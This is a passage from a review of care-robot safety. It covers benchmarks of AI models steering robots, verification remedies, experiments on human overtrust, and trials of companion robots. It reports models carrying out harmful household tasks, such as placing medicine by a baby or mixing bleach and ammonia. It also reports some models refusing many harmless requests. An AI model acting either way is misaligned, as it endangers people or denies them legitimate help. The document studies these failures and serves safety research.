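| Claude (Anthropic) | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.7% |
| All 72 models | 54.4% |

Newer models did better, and so did larger ones among open-weight models. Extra training on medical text made no clear difference, since 7 of 14 medical models did better than the general models they came from. The models complied more often with plausible-sounding instructions, such as delaying an emergency response or adjusting a device, than with openly destructive ones.

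The researchers also rewrote every instruction as a harmless one, to catch models that refuse everything. Most models passed, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, rates high enough that a resident would probably stop asking the robot for help.

Some of the "harmful" instructions are harmful only in certain contexts. One is to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately, with no indication of who is speaking. The robot should refuse a visitor who gives this instruction, but refusing a doctor could kill the patient. A model's score on such an item therefore partly measures its guess about who is speaking.

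### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Many accidents start with an innocent request, so a robot also has to notice danger for itself. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this ability. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports. One is about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at recognising risks in videos and at judging whether a given action would reduce the risk, where the top score was 74%. When the researchers stated a robot's physical limits and asked which objects it could handle, every model broke the limits in more than a third of cases.

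The models in those tests only answered questions, but Sun and colleagues tested models that controlled a robot. They used seven: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and four from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). The five tasks included stabbing a doll, heating a can of compressed air and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup.

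| How the model took part | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Explained in text how to do the task | 73% |
| Wrote a program for the simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved the simulated robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Moved the real robot's grippers (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. Missing information does not explain the drop, because the models controlling the simulated robot never refused to heat the can, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. Results in simulation closely matched those on the real robot, which is encouraging for testers because simulated trials are cheaper and cannot injure anyone.

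Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve models in 91 simulated household scenes, such as one where a cat is in the path of a microwave door that the robot has to close. They first asked each model whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, and then had it control the robot. Here are six of the twelve:

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
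|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

The other six (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Maverick) each refused in fewer than 11% of episodes. The last three caused little harm, mainly because they could rarely do the tasks.

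The poisoning scenes are the most relevant to care robots. In these scenes, the robot was asked to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaning fluid beside food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm 61.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 set medicine down next to a baby while carefully keeping the robot's arm clear of the baby.

"Harm" here means that the simulation reached a dangerous arrangement, though a closed bottle near a kitten is a smaller risk than a hot pan on a hand. Chang and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and did not mention safety in the models' general instructions, so a finished product with its own safeguards might do better. Refusing was the only safe response in these scenes, but a good home robot would often offer an alternative, such as putting the medicine on a high shelf.

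In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed all five harmful tasks that researchers gave it on a real robot arm, including carrying a cup of water over exposed computer memory. The researchers ran each task only once, so the results confirm that the problem exists outside simulation but are too few to estimate a failure rate.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) cannot refuse an instruction in words. Most of the VLAs that Chang and colleagues tested caused little harm because they were clumsy. After further training on harmless demonstrations, one VLA, π0.5, completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate also rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A low accident rate is therefore poor evidence that a robot is safe if it rarely completes its tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that small errors, such as gripping too hard during a handover, are more serious when the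 person is old or has limited mobility.

Current models have been tested on household hazards, but the 270 care instructions predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that measures whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions.

Google DeepMind's newest ASIMOV benchmark, from July 2026, tests whether a planning model refuses to pass unsafe commands to a vision-language-action (VLA) model and asks for human help when unsure. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, its planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. That rule would suit a warehouse, but a robot that followed it could not help a person dress. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical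 work, such as healthcare.

### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to give the model written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, describes ways to generate "constitutions" for robots and amend them automatically so that a model's answers agree better with the benchmark. A resident could read a constitution as easily as a set of SLEEC rules, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

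Reminders have had modest effects. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models to behave responsibly, the models' mean violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. One of them, the small medical model MedGemma 4B, began to refuse 96.3% of harmless requests. Harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% when Chang and colleagues reminded their twelve models that the people and animals in the images were living beings.

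Safety training also helps. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), it raised the share of π0.5's attempts that met the safety requirements from 85.0% to 90.8%. If the 90.8% rate held in a home, a robot doing ten tasks a day would still break a requirement in about nine tasks every ten days.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a way to find such failures automatically. One model generates misleading instructions or altered images, the robot's model responds, and a third model grades the response. Developers can then train the robot's model on the failures, but the search covers only the attacks that the first model generates.

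### Checks outside the model

Other remedies give a guarantee without opening up the model. Each guarantee has its own conditions:

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Verified governor | No command that breaks its rules reaches the motors | Correct sensor readings, and rules that cover the hazard |
| Plan check | The translated plan meets the requirements | A faithful translation, and a robot that carries out the plan |
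| Statistical guarantee | The robot's perception is right at least a stated share of the time | New situations that resemble the ones used for calibration |
| Formal Raising | The robot picks the best-ranked option available | Correct descriptions of the options, and at least one good option |

A verified governor, like the supervisor in Safe-ROS, works the same way whether the software it supervises is learned or hand-written. Benjumea and colleagues recommend Safe-ROS for structured places with well-defined hazards, and few homes fit that description. A governor that enforces a minimum distance could stop an arm that was about to hit the cat. But it would not have stopped Claude Fable 5.2 from putting the medicine beside the baby, because the arm stayed clear of the baby. Preventing that would require a rule about medicine and children, and sensors that recognise both.

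*LEASH* (2026) presents a safety layer that developers can add to almost any model that controls a robot. Its three checkpoints use the same safety policy as the planner. Repeated checks may catch a mistake made at one checkpoint, but a hazard missing from the shared policy could pass all three.

Checking a plan before the robot moves is easiest when the model has to build it from a fixed set of skills, as in Nakao and Takemoto's simulation. An ordinary program can then translate each step into logic. Suppose someone tells the robot to give patient A the tablets labelled for patient B. A suitable requirement is

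always (robot gives medicine m to patient p → the label on m names p).

The plan "go to the cart, pick up B's tablets, give them to A" fails the check at its third step, even if the person's request sounded innocent. The checker can return that step to the model as a counterexample and prompt it for another plan. Checking one short plan takes almost no time, but the checker must run again whenever the model changes its plan.

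Omissions are harder to catch than prohibited actions, because a robot that obeys an instruction to ignore an alarm may have an empty plan, which breaks no prohibition. The requirements must also include duties, such as alerting a nurse within a minute of an alarm. If a second language model translates the plan for checking, a translation error could let an unacceptable plan pass. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that receives its instruction directly from the user outputs only a stream of movements, so there is no plan to translate.

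Both methods rely on perception, for which statistics can sometimes provide a guarantee. One technique, conformal prediction, makes a recogniser give several possible answers when it is unsure. Suppose it has to tell whether a person on the floor has agreed to a call, refused or not answered, and it gives each answer a probability. The designers could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 recordings for which they know the true answer.
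2. For each recording, calculate a doubt score: 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and call the 95th smallest q.
4. In use, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible answer, and keep every answer for which this is at most q.

Then

P(the true answer is among those kept) ≥ 95/100,

however the recogniser works inside. If the robot keeps only "refused", it can respect the refusal. If it keeps both "refused" and "not answered", it can ask again.

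The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the 99 recordings, so a new microphone or a noisy visitor could invalidate it. It is also an average over all users. If 9% of users have slurred speech, for example after a recent stroke, and the method succeeds for only 65% of them but 98% of clear speakers, the overall success rate is still 95%.

### Ranking the options: a worked case

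*Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, combines ranked principles, as in ETHAN, with learned models. A model or planner proposes actions, and a small readable program compares them. Suppose a resident with diabetes has skipped lunch and made the robot promise not to tell anyone. The robot predicts serious harm and has three options: keep quiet, pressure her with a false story that her daughter is on the way and will be upset, or tell the daughter. With the paper's illustrative priorities, the comparison might look like this:

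| Property and priority | Keep quiet | False story | Tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid serious harm (90) | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Respect autonomy (70) | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Do not manipulate (60) | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Be truthful (50) | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Protect privacy (40) | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Keep commitments (30) | Kept | Kept | Broken |

Like ETHAN, the program counts the rules each option breaks, starting with the highest priority. It rejects keeping quiet at priority 90 and the false story at priority 70, so the robot tells the daughter. Nobody had to write an emergency exception to the privacy rule, and the program can still report that the robot broke a confidence and a promise.

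Telling the daughter arguably also overrides the resident's autonomy. If so, the two remaining options would tie at 70, and the false story would lose at 60 instead. The result depends on the prediction of serious harm but not on this judgement. If the software classifies the risk as minor, keeping quiet breaks no rule and is chosen.

Suppose the resident also has a son. Telling him breaks the same properties as telling the daughter, so the program reports the case as "underdetermined". The robot might then ask the resident which of them she would prefer it to tell.

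This verdict shows when options are tied, but not when the robot is unsure of the facts. A robot that is 51% sure of serious harm gets the same firm answer as one that is 99% sure. A designer could run the comparison twice, once with the harm and once without, and have the robot consult a person whenever the answers differ, as they do for the resident who skipped lunch.

The method also has strict rules, which lower-ranked benefits cannot outweigh. In Drechsler and Plump's example, non-discrimination is a strict rule, so the program rejects a discriminatory action whenever it has an alternative that breaks no strict rule. Because each option gets its own fixed counts, preferences cannot form a cycle, as they could in the first model of the NAO robot.

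Drechsler and Plump also want to use the program's verdicts as training examples for a model. Such training can make bad proposals rarer but can't rule them out, so the guarantee covers only actions that the program compares before the robot acts. They demonstrated the program on hand-written cases, without a learned model or a robot. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of a large language model with current techniques.

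### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a form that a computer can check. Governors, plan checkers and ranking programs are ordinary software, so AI could probably verify them too, and re-verify them after every update. It might also find general proofs to replace exhaustive searches like the NAO's.

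A proof checker does not check whether the proved statement is what anyone wanted. Care-O-bot's medicine formula, for example, did not require the robot to say anything. An AI could have proved it in seconds, and the user might still have missed her tablets. Producing proofs this quickly makes such mistakes easier to overlook, because people will have many more statements to read, each with a valid proof.

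AI can also help draft the requirements, as it can with SLEEC rules. Drechsler and Plump would have human experts approve any requirements that a language model drafts from policy documents. But the experts would still have to decide, for instance, whether it matters more to keep a resident's secret or to make sure she has lunch.

Linking a robot's symbols to what its sensors detect is a separate problem. Software security is well suited to proof because programmers can define a memory error exactly in terms of what a program does. There is no such definition of "she has refused" in terms of pixels and sound. Designers have to test the robot with people to find out how often it recognises a refusal correctly, including people who mumble, change their minds or say "no" when they mean "not yet".

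## Experiments on when people trust a robot

A robot that recognises a refusal 95% of the time is of little use to its user if she ignores it, and may harm her if she assumes it is always right. Ideally, people would rely on a robot more when it works well and less after they see it fail. Mazzola and colleagues call this aim "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot that meets people's expectations and gives them enough information to understand its behaviour. Two experiments, both about ten years old, suggest that people's trust in a robot can depend very little on its reliability.

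### The faulty robot in the Robot House

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to do what it asks. They brought 40 people aged 19 to 60, one at a time, to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. In the scenario, each participant was visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a robot received them.

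For one group, the robot did whatever they selected and drove smoothly to its destination. For the other, it sometimes carried out the wrong instruction or set off in the wrong direction. It then asked everyone to do four odd things:

1. Throw away a pile of unopened letters.
2. Pour orange juice into a plant.
3. Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
4. Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot gave them.

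*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) reports that participants who met the faulty robot noticed its faults and found it less helpful, reliable, competent and trustworthy. Yet they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants across both groups poured juice into the plant. People's willingness did depend on whether they could undo the result of the request.

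The experiment was too small to show that faults have no effect on compliance. If each group had 20 people and about two thirds of them poured the juice, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 29 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 20 points.

In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same researchers analysed how participants explained their decisions, and classed 26 of the 40 (65%) as having been on "autopilot", simply following instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight said they would not normally behave this way or had complied because it was an experiment. The true number may be higher, since nobody asked participants about this directly. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researchers.

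People will do strange things in experiments even when the request comes from a researcher rather than a robot. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports an experiment in which all but three participants agreed to hit a "shatterproof" robot. Their reasons included the researcher's authority, curiosity and the belief that hitting it was a necessary part of the study. A participant who pours juice into a plant in the Robot House may therefore be trusting the university to have chosen a plant that doesn't matter.

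### Following a robot in a fire alarm

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) raised the apparent stakes in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. While each participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm.

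When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through, according to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*. All 26 followed it, although the researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved a poor guide. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had thought some people would probably trust the robot as a guide, but had not expected everyone to.

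This result is stronger than one might expect from such a small sample. If all 13 people who saw the robot perform badly went on to follow it, probably at least 79% of similar people would do so in the same situation (the lower 95% confidence limit).

Following the robot was less clearly a mistake. The familiar way out led through the smoke, and the robot pointed away from it. Washburn and colleagues add that only a third of participants had noticed the doorway they came in through, and that several participants mentioned the robot's illuminated sign, which identified it as an emergency guide. According to the same account, people in follow-up trials stopped trusting the robot only if it had never worked or if it pointed them into a dark room with a couch in the way.

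Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly at all times or clearly show when it is malfunctioning. Perfection is unattainable, but a runtime monitor could help with the second option by switching off the robot's "follow me" lights when its navigation fails. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Alan Wagner, a member of the original team, still reported that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

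### Attempts to repeat the results

Kannan, Yu and colleagues repeated a simplified version of the Robot House experiment with students at Carnegie Mellon University in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* Compliance was again similar for the correct and faulty robots. Trust ratings were also similar, unlike in the original, and were highest for a robot that made two mistakes and then got something right. None of the differences in trust was statistically significant. The reported group averages are all whole numbers or thirds, which suggests about three people per group, so the replication is very weak evidence for or against the original findings.

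Washburn and colleagues got a different result in a university library. Students followed a delivery robot to three stops, the last of them an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door, but this was hardly a refusal, because the robot only beeped and participants were unsure what they were meant to do. When the robot bumped into the door, all three people who saw it thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. A fault seems to reduce trust when it is obvious and happens at the moment of decision. In the two earlier experiments, the faults came before the request and during a different task.

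The library study also gave weak evidence that a pleasant robot can distract people. On another route, the robot stopped beside an emergency exit. Six of 14 individuals or groups noticed the door when the robot communicated by beeps, but none of six did when it spoke. Participants also rated the talking robot as clearer and more concerned for their interests, although a hidden person was steering it in both cases.

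### Why the measures disagree

Trust has no agreed unit, so researchers measure it in several ways. Each measure also picks up other things:

| Measure | Example | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rating "I can trust the robot" from 1 to 7 | Liking the robot, or wanting to please the researchers |
| Compliance | Throwing away letters when the robot asks | Politeness, curiosity, or a belief that the researchers are responsible |
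| Reliance | No longer checking whether a tablet was taken | Having no time or no alternative |
| Bodily signals | Heart rate or eye movements | Excitement, effort or fear |

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* that questionnaires are the most common method because they are cheap and easy to repeat. But a general rating of a robot may not predict how a person will respond to a particular request. A participant may consider the robot unreliable and still see no harm in opening a laptop. People also refuse requests from robots they trust. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* describes reactance, in which people resist because they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. For example, a resident could trust a robot's medical reminders completely and still refuse her tablets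 because she is tired of taking orders.

In care, people can also rely on a robot without complying with it. A man who ignores every suggestion from his robot may still count on it to notice if he falls. The Robot House and evacuation experiments measured whether people did what a robot indicated, which shows little about this kind of reliance, as when a son stops telephoning in the evenings because the robot is there.

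None of these measures shows overtrust unless the researchers also record whether the robot was right. One simple way to do this is to calculate

C = P(follow | robot right) − P(follow | robot wrong).

C is 1 for somebody who follows only good advice and 0 for somebody who follows all advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) gives enough data to estimate C roughly, although it tested an automated aid rather than a robot. The aid was right 87% of the time, and people agreed with it 87% of the time overall. They agreed with 71% of its wrong recommendations, so they caught fewer than a third of its errors. Together, these figures imply that they agreed with about 89% of its right recommendations, which makes C about 0.18.

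In the same experiment, participants who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for those who did not. Agreement with the aid barely differed between the groups (88% against 86%), and the explanations had no effect on how often participants accepted its mistakes. The explanations therefore raised stated trust without making the aid more reliable or its users better at judging it. An explanation that is wrong but convincing could also do harm, a risk that Mazzola and colleagues raise about explanations from language models.

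### Raising trust without improving the robot

A robot's face can affect how much people trust it before it has done anything. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, showed 32 people eight faces on Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The four faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and the four with narrow eyes averaged 3.7. Participants also played a game in which they could give the robot tokens that would multiply in value, with no guarantee of getting any back. Eye shape significantly affected how much they risked, although the robot's behaviour stayed the same. Larger eyes did not increase trust, and some people found them "alien". Because each person saw all eight faces in a row, they may have paid more attention to the eyes than they would at home.

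A plausible job can have a similar effect. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes an experiment in which a robot asked students to let it into their residence hall. Most individuals refused, but individuals let it in 76% of the time when it carried cookies and posed as a courier for an invented company. Many of those who let it in knew it was a security risk, according to Washburn and colleagues, and only one of the 108 participants asked whether it had card access.

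*Cognitive Trust in HRI* is more worrying for care, because the robot's attentiveness affected how competent people believed it was. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search a large outdoor area for cubes marked with clues to a code. The competent dog led them to useful cubes, while the incompetent one often chose useless cubes or missed useful ones. In half of the sessions, the dog attentively followed the student around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not. In the other half, it kept its distance.

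People rated the attentive dog that searched badly about as trustworthy as a competent dog. When the dog was not attentive, searching badly substantially reduced trust. Attentiveness raised trust without improving the search. The same effect could lead the owner of a chatty companion robot to assume that it would notice a fall.

People may regain some of their lost trust in a robot after it apologises. Naderi and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, fetching bricks and counting them. After failing, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is fairly sensible, since an apology shows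 that the robot can communicate but not that it can do the task. All participants received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one.

Age made some difference. The youngest participants had the largest but shortest-lived changes in trust, those in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery, and older participants changed least. "Older" here means older than the mid-twenties, so these results provide almost no evidence about people in their eighties.

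Some apologies also contain useful information. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. In one version, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In a third, it named the fault and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected the mistake.

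People rated both robots that acknowledged their failures above the one that did not. The robot that only admitted to a possible fault was no better at puzzles than the one that admitted nothing, but it gave its partner a reason to check, so some of the extra trust was deserved. The researchers scripted the failures, whereas a real robot would have to detect its own failure before it could acknowledge it.

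Researchers at the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations and promises, as Safety+Health reports in *‘Three strikes’*. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. The researchers saw this as a reason to develop better strategies. But if a care robot keeps failing, losing trust in it may be the right outcome, and a more persuasive apology would only delay its repair.

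Trust can also rise because a robot behaves better. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read ten scenarios in which somebody gave a robot an unsafe order. They rated their trust in a robot that obeyed at 2.84 out of 7. A robot that refused out of concern for people scored 6.11, and one that refused and proposed a safer alternative scored 6.20. People trusted the safer robots more, but these were written scenarios about unsafe orders, and a resident may react less favourably when her own robot refuses her at home.

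### From the laboratory to a person with dementia

Salem and colleagues worry that a malfunctioning robot might remind someone with dementia about the same dose several times, and that the person might take it each time. Care-O-bot's rules could have produced a repeated reminder if an open fridge interrupted the robot at the wrong moment. No experiment can ethically test whether someone with dementia would take a real second dose, so researchers have to extrapolate from experiments in which people poured juice into plants at a robot's request.

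These experiments could overstate or understate how readily people would comply with a robot at home. Participants know that a university has approved the study and that nobody will let them come to harm, which probably makes them more compliant than they would be at home. But a robot at home may have the authority of the daughter who bought it or the doctor who recommended it. Someone who depends on the robot is also less free to ignore it than a student who will leave in half an hour.

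To trust a robot less after a mistake, a person has to notice the mistake, remember it and connect it with the next request. The participants in the Robot House noticed the mistakes and could remember them, but their compliance hardly changed. A person with dementia who has forgotten by lunchtime that the robot went to the wrong room at breakfast is unlikely to adjust more than they did. An apology may also be ineffective, or confusing, if the user no longer remembers what it is for.

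The faults staged in experiments, such as a robot driving the wrong way, are also unusually visible and give the user some warning. But a robot that has stopped detecting falls looks exactly like one that works, so its user has no reason to trust it less. The robot has to test itself for such faults and report the result to the user, and preferably to a carer as well.

Short experiments don't show how trust changes as people get used to a robot. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. This may be overtrust, or people may have learned which errors to expect and how to work round them. Salem and colleagues ask what happens if a robot works correctly for two years and then makes one serious mistake. By then its owner might have stopped checking it, which an hour-long laboratory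 session cannot reproduce.

I expect experiments in other settings would also find that people's behaviour towards a robot can be inconsistent with their opinion of it, but the percentages will almost certainly differ.

### Does proof earn trust?

In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a 2025 position paper from the University of Southampton, Salehi Fathabadi argues that formal guarantees consistently fail to make people trust robots. Hospital administrators cannot interpret a proof, and train operators may override a verified controller because they do not understand its decisions. On this view, technically sound robots stay unused because researchers who verify robots and researchers who study trust have worked too separately.

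ETHAN's designers wanted regulators to use its proofs as evidence for certification, since a regulator can employ people who read temporal logic. If this works, users need to trust only the regulator and don't have to understand the proofs, much as airline passengers board an aircraft without reading its safety documents.

Neither side has much evidence. Salehi Fathabadi cites a survey in which only 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI, but it was not about verified robots. The example of the train operators is an illustration, not an experiment. Salem and colleagues point out that a user may still find a certified robot frightening. She may also doubt its makers' intentions, which a certificate for safe movement would not address. For example, she may suspect that the robot sends health information to her doctor without telling her.

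The experiments count against one part of the Southampton argument. Participants followed robots that had no guarantee, and in the evacuation some followed one they had just seen fail. For them the danger was trusting the robot too much, and a certificate might have made that worse. Information may also have less influence than either side hopes. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that social robots trigger instinctive responses that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works, just as they grow attached to film characters they know are fictional.

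Salehi Fathabadi proposes to verify trust-related properties alongside safety. For an action a, a context c and a user u, the proposed definition amounts to

Trustworthy(a, c, u) = Explainable(a, u's expertise) and Predictable(a, c's task) and Safe(a, c's constraints).

This is a reasonable start on defining trustworthiness, and it rightly lets an explanation suit an engineer but not a resident. The problem is the plan to define these properties by behaviours that experiments have linked to trust. The robotic dog's hopping would qualify, though it did not help anyone find a cube. A developer could then prove that a robot has the behaviours that make people trust it, whether or not they should. It would be safer to include only behaviours that help people tell when the robot is right, which is what C measures.

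Salehi Fathabadi lists the effect of verification on people's trust as an open research question. No published experiment appears to have compared users who were told that a robot was formally verified with users who did not know. Researchers could tell half of the participants that engineers had proved that the robot always goes to the kitchen when sent, then see whether those participants also rely on it more for something the proof does not cover, such as understanding speech. If so, telling people about the proof would be creating overtrust. Researchers could also tell a further group that the proof assumes nobody rings the doorbell, and then ring it during the experiment.

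## Field trials, interviews and surveys in care

A care-home resident could rely on a robot exactly as much as they should and still not benefit from it. To find out whether robots help people, researchers have to bring them into care and compare people who get one with people who don't. Most of these trials involve companion robots, which are much easier to provide than robots that help someone cook.

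### The seal and the switched-off seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, describe what was then the largest trial of Paro, the robotic baby seal. They recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in and around Brisbane, and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, each resident got Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, residents got the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The other nine homes continued their usual care. An assistant introduced the seal with a fixed script and then let the resident use it as they liked, so the results don't depend on the assistant's enthusiasm.

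This trial is unusually informative because it included a switched-off seal as a comparison. Residents might enjoy any soft toy, or the visit that comes with it, and a comparison with usual care alone could not separate those effects from the effect of the seal's robotic features.

The researchers filmed the residents and coded their behaviour, and asked care staff to rate each resident's agitation. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The researchers counted 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

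| Outcome | Paro against switched-off seal | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | No seal to look at |
| Talking to or about the seal | 0.29 | No seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, from video | No clear difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The robotics therefore got residents to look and talk more. That may have some value, because residents otherwise spent much of the time sitting, wandering or asleep, but they may have looked more simply because people tend to look at things that move. Over the whole trial, the robotics had no detectable effect on mood or agitation beyond that of the toy.

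Part of Paro's appeal was its novelty. Pleasure was higher with Paro than with usual care, but the difference fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10, and had disappeared five weeks after the sessions stopped.

Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, this anger came from a few people, who were upset because the session interrupted them, because other residents kept handling the seal, or because somebody took it away. The staff ratings are the weakest part of the trial, because many staff did not complete the forms and the published before-and-after scores cover only 209 of the 415 residents.

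Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy can work well when money is short and that care homes should not use Paro to replace staff time.

### Pooling the trials

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. Fourteen involved older adults with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and many of the others involved children. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, and positive values mean better outcomes with the robot.

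| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Likely range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

The last column matters most to the manager of a care home because it gives the range in which the true effect in one new home would probably lie. For every outcome, that range includes both benefit and harm. The confidence interval concerns the average effect over all settings.

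Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions, was statistically significant. Kim and Jeon repeated the calculation six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and the result was no longer significant in five of the six. They rated no trial as having a low risk of bias, partly because participants inevitably know whether they have a robot. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

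An earlier analysis looks more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025), a review of reviews, reports that Ong and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found a significant reduction in agitation of 0.38, but no change in depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon's estimate for agitation was similar, at 0.32. The two teams differ more on how certain the effect is than on its size. Kim and Jeon used a correction that usually widens the confidence interval when there are few trials, and they took care not to count the same residents twice.

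Robots might well calm some people with dementia a little, but nobody can guarantee that they will do so in a particular care home. The trials provide even less evidence about private homes, since only two of the 34 took place in a home or community setting.

### Loneliness, and who was talking

The results for loneliness look much better. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,083 older adults in *Wired for companionship* and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.59, which they call large. In the eight studies with a control group, the reduction was 0.88.

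Both figures are probably too high. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash ran a statistical test and found signs that small studies with disappointing results are missing from the literature. They argue that lopsided results are natural, because a companion robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. But studies that found no change could also be missing, and including them would lower the average. One of the eight controlled studies, of a robotic cat and 36 people in a Turkish hospital, also reported a far larger effect than studies in people's own homes.

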